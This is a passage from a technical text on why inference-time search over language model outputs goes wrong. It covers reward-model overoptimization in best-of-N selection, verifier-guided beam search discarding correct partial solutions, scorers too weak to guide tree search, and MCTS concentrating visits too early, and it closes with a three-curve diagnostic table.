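This guarantee covers only the formalised statement. If the translation into Lean accidentally assumes that a number is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of the theorem, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction, but that proof does not solve the original problem.

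### Exploiting the reward model

A reward model gives a score rather than a pass or fail, and a system that returns the highest-scoring candidate favours candidates the model overrates. Suppose each score is the sum of a candidate's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any lead over the mean score is error. The highest of 10 scores is on average about 2.2 above the mean score, but that candidate's true quality is only about 1.1 above the mean quality. With 100 candidates, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.8.

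In this example, true quality rises with more candidates, but more slowly than the score. True quality can fall if the reward model greatly overrates a few candidates. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else. The chance of returning nonsense is about 1% with 10 candidates and 63% with 1,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this effect carefully. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. When they picked the best of n chat replies using a small model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. The curve followed

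R = d · (α − β·d), where d = √( ln n − (n − 1)/n ).

Here d measures how far the selection moves the output away from ordinary sampling, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). A decline can be hard to spot in a short experiment because d grows slowly with n, from 2.4 at 1,000 replies to 3.2 at 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

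More training data brings diminishing returns, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the achievable gain grows roughly as √(min(ln M, K)), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is d². When ln M is smaller than K, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 25%. Selecting more aggressively than the data supports can make the results worse.

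A tree search can reach that point with few samples because it selects at every step. Choosing the best of 8 options at each of 8 steps generates about as much text as 8 complete solutions, but the steps' K values add up to the K of choosing the best of roughly 42,000 complete solutions. This is only a rough indication of the risk, because Gao and colleagues warn that K is a poor way to compare different methods.

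#### A limit on best-of-N, and a more cautious rule

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the problem isn't specific to one kind of reward model. Their bound on how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal selector has two main parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/N, because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The other is √N · ε, where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary samples, so quadrupling N doubles it. They construct cases in which the actual loss grows at about this second rate, so a low average error doesn't make a large N safe.

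Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, chooses at random among the better candidates. It first finds a cutoff λ such that

(1/N) · Σ max( 0, (r_i − λ)/β ) = 1,

where r_i is the reward of candidate i and β sets the level of caution. It then picks candidates with probability roughly proportional to r_i − λ, ignoring any below the cutoff. For rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 with β = 0.2, λ is 0.53, and the top three candidates have probabilities of about 58%, 33% and 8%. Among 1,000 candidates with the same β and rewards between 0 and 1, a single overrated one would usually have a probability of 0.5% or less. Best-of-N would always return it.

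The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to a single sample from Phi-3-mini. Best-of-N used 8,192 candidates, and the pessimistic rule used the best β for each reward model.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

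Using the weakest reward model to choose among thousands of answers gave worse results than picking one at random, and cautious selection rules did not help with the two strongest reward models. Many of the differences between selection rules across the paper's three benchmarks are not statistically significant, so a better reward model is likely to help more than a better rule.

The warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy falls. The simplest response is to measure accuracy on problems with known answers and stop at the search size N where it peaks. Using a different scorer for the final choice may also help, if it makes different mistakes from the first.

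### Discarding the correct paths

Poor scores can also do damage during the search, by eliminating a correct solution before it is complete. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied this with beam search. They compared its coverage with that of repeated sampling, so the choice of final answer did not affect the results.

The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, between beam search and repeated sampling on MATH when both produced the same number of complete solutions. The policy model was DeepSeekMath 7B.

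| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guidance helped when there was only one solution and hurt when there were 32. The losses were generally larger on harder problems, where search is supposed to help. Beam search also sampled eight options for every step it kept, so it generated far more text than repeated sampling.

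Yu and colleagues investigated why searches failed by completing partial solutions several times and counting one as valid if any completion reached the correct answer. In 77–89% of the failed searches guided by a value model, the search generated valid partial solutions at some step but discarded them all. In the other failures, the policy model generated no valid partial solution at some step.

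They then tried selecting partial solutions at random, giving higher-scoring ones a higher probability. This kept a valid partial solution more often than always taking the top scores, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 on the unfamiliar level 5 problems. Selection was nearly uniform in the setting that produced these gains. For scores between 0 and 1, the best option was at most about 10% more likely to be chosen than the worst. One possible reason for the gains is that the top-scoring options often resemble each other and share the same mistake. The team didn't test whether random selection also improved the final answers.

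Monte Carlo tree search is less likely than beam search to lose correct solutions because it can return to a low-scoring branch, but with a budget of only a few dozen iterations it may never do so. If its coverage falls behind that of repeated sampling as the budget grows, the search is losing correct solutions. Running several separate trees, or using part of the budget for independent samples, reduces this loss.

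### Scorers too weak to guide a tree

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested how good a scorer has to be by degrading a perfect one. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K. The scorer compared each program's result with the correct one, but with a set probability it returned the opposite score.

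Tree search did worse than best-of-N when the scorer was right 80% of the time or less, and began to do better at about 90%. The search gives each step the highest score among its simulated completions, so a single scoring error can make a bad step look good. If a bad step has five wrong completions and the scorer is right 80% of the time, the chance that at least one completion gets a high score is 67%. With a scorer that is right 90% of the time, the chance is still 41%.

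The models of the time fell short of this threshold on database queries. Given one correct and one wrong query from Bird, CodeLlama-13B scored the correct one higher only 49.4% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo did so 76.2% of the time. In half of the CodeLlama errors that Chen and colleagues examined, the model gave the higher score to a query that couldn't run. Giving such queries a score of 0, and showing the scorer the results of the others, improved its accuracy considerably.

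The table shows the share of queries that gave the correct result. Best-of-N used five samples, and the first two rows used CodeLlama-13B fine-tuned as a scorer.

| Scorer | Spider, best-of-N | Spider, tree search | Bird, best-of-N | Bird, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the query only | 61.5% | 56.0% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| Also sees the result of running it | 70.3% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 21.7% |
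| Perfect | 71.0% | 76.2% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

The improved scorer was right on 88.5% of pairs from Spider and 85.1% from Bird, but tree search still did slightly worse than best-of-N. Tree search also took 266 seconds per Bird query, compared with 16 for best-of-N. It did better than best-of-N only with the perfect scorer, and the difference was statistically significant only on Spider.

Current models are much better judges, so the low scores in this study are out of date. The 90% threshold probably depends on the depth of the tree and how the search combines scores. But the search still needs an accurate judge, and accuracy is harder to achieve on unfinished solutions, whose scores Cinquin and colleagues found least reliable.

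On Spider, tree search got 28 questions wrong that best-of-N got right. In 17 of these, the scorer ranked a wrong query above a correct one. In the other 11, the search stopped before it found a correct query.

If best-of-N does better than tree search with the same scorer and budget, the scorer is too weak to guide the search. The easiest fix is to score only complete solutions and to run the code whenever possible. Wei and colleagues likewise find that tree search works best when finished solutions can be checked reliably.

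### Concentrating too early

A search can also go wrong by concentrating its visits on a few steps. When Ugadiarov and colleagues gave an AlphaZero-style search more computation, its accuracy eventually fell. The search chose the most visited branch, so early mistakes became harder to undo as visits accumulated. This problem led them to replace PUCT at the root.

ReSCALE keeps the same policy and value models but changes how the search chooses among the first steps. To draw a varied set of steps, it first adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each step's prior, then takes the steps with the highest totals. This is equivalent to sampling steps without replacement in proportion to their priors.

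Sequential Halving then divides the budget among these steps in rounds. With 8 branches and 24 simulations, there are three rounds of 8 simulations each:

| Round | Branches left | Simulations per branch | Dropped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The last two candidates end up with seven simulations each, so neither can be chosen just for having more visits. Under PUCT, one branch could receive 20 of the 24 simulations.

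After each round, ReSCALE ranks the branches by

g + ln P + (50 + n_max) · v,

where g is the Gumbel number, P is the prior, v is the branch's value so far and n_max is the number of visits to the most visited branch. The value dominates this sum. After the first round, a difference of 0.1 in value counts for 5.1, while the difference between priors of 0.5 and 0.1 counts for only 1.6. ReSCALE therefore spreads the visits more evenly, but it can't correct a value model that is consistently wrong.

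Further down the tree, ReSCALE combines priors and values into a target share of visits for each step and picks the step furthest below its target.

The table shows average accuracy over different settings for LLaMA2-7B. Larger budgets allowed wider and deeper trees as well as more simulations.

| Task | Budget in tokens | Standard search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
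| GSM8K | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game24 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game24 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, standard search's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.6% between the medium and large budgets, while ReSCALE's rose from 57.9% to 58.4%. Best-of-32 with the same value model scored 53.4% on GSM8K using about 3,500 tokens and 54.1% on Game24 using about 2,500.

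In a separate test on GSM8K with 50 simulations, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Switching from Sequential Halving back to PUCT lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. Dividing visits evenly therefore mattered more than choosing branches randomly.

Standard search's drop in accuracy is clearer than ReSCALE's rise. Results varied by about a point between settings, so ReSCALE may have plateaued despite its half-point gain. Its best setting at the smallest GSM8K budget reached 58.6%, slightly above its average at the largest. The experiments ran LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023, on only two tasks, so they don't show whether current models have the same problem.

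Recording how many visits each first step gets makes it easy to see whether the search is concentrating on one branch. If one branch takes nearly all the visits and accuracy falls as the budget grows, Sequential Halving or a larger exploration constant is worth trying. A high visit count alone is weak evidence of a problem, since a good search should also favour a branch that is better.

### A diagnostic with three curves

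One way to notice when the search goes wrong is to run the system on a few hundred problems with known answers, doubling the budget several times, and plot three averages for each budget: coverage, the accuracy of the returned answers, and the verifier score of those answers. If the verifier is a set of tests, the share of problems with a program that passes them all replaces the verifier score. The coverage of repeated sampling with the same budget can be plotted for comparison.

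A comparison of search budgets should use a new search for each budget, because coverage can never fall within one long search, where the tree keeps every candidate it has found. A rising verifier score is also not evidence of progress by itself, since the highest score tends to rise as the search adds candidates, even if the scores are random.

| Coverage | Accuracy | Verifier score | Likely cause | What to try |
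|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | rises | the extra budget is working | continue until the gain no longer justifies the cost |
| rises | flat | flat or rising | the verifier misses correct candidates or passes wrong ones | better tests or a better scorer |
| rises | falls | rises | the search is exploiting the scorer's mistakes | a smaller budget, a more cautious selection rule or a second scorer |
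| below repeated sampling | flat or falling | rises | the search discards correct paths or concentrates too early | more random selection, Sequential Halving or separate trees |
| flat, also for repeated sampling | flat | flat or rising | the policy model can't solve the remaining problems | a stronger policy model |

Finishing some of the neglected branches several times each separates the two causes in the fourth row. If the branches often lead to correct answers despite low scores, the cause is the scorer. If they have good scores but few visits, the cause is the selection rule. With 300 problems and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a small dip is worth acting on only if it persists across repeated runs.
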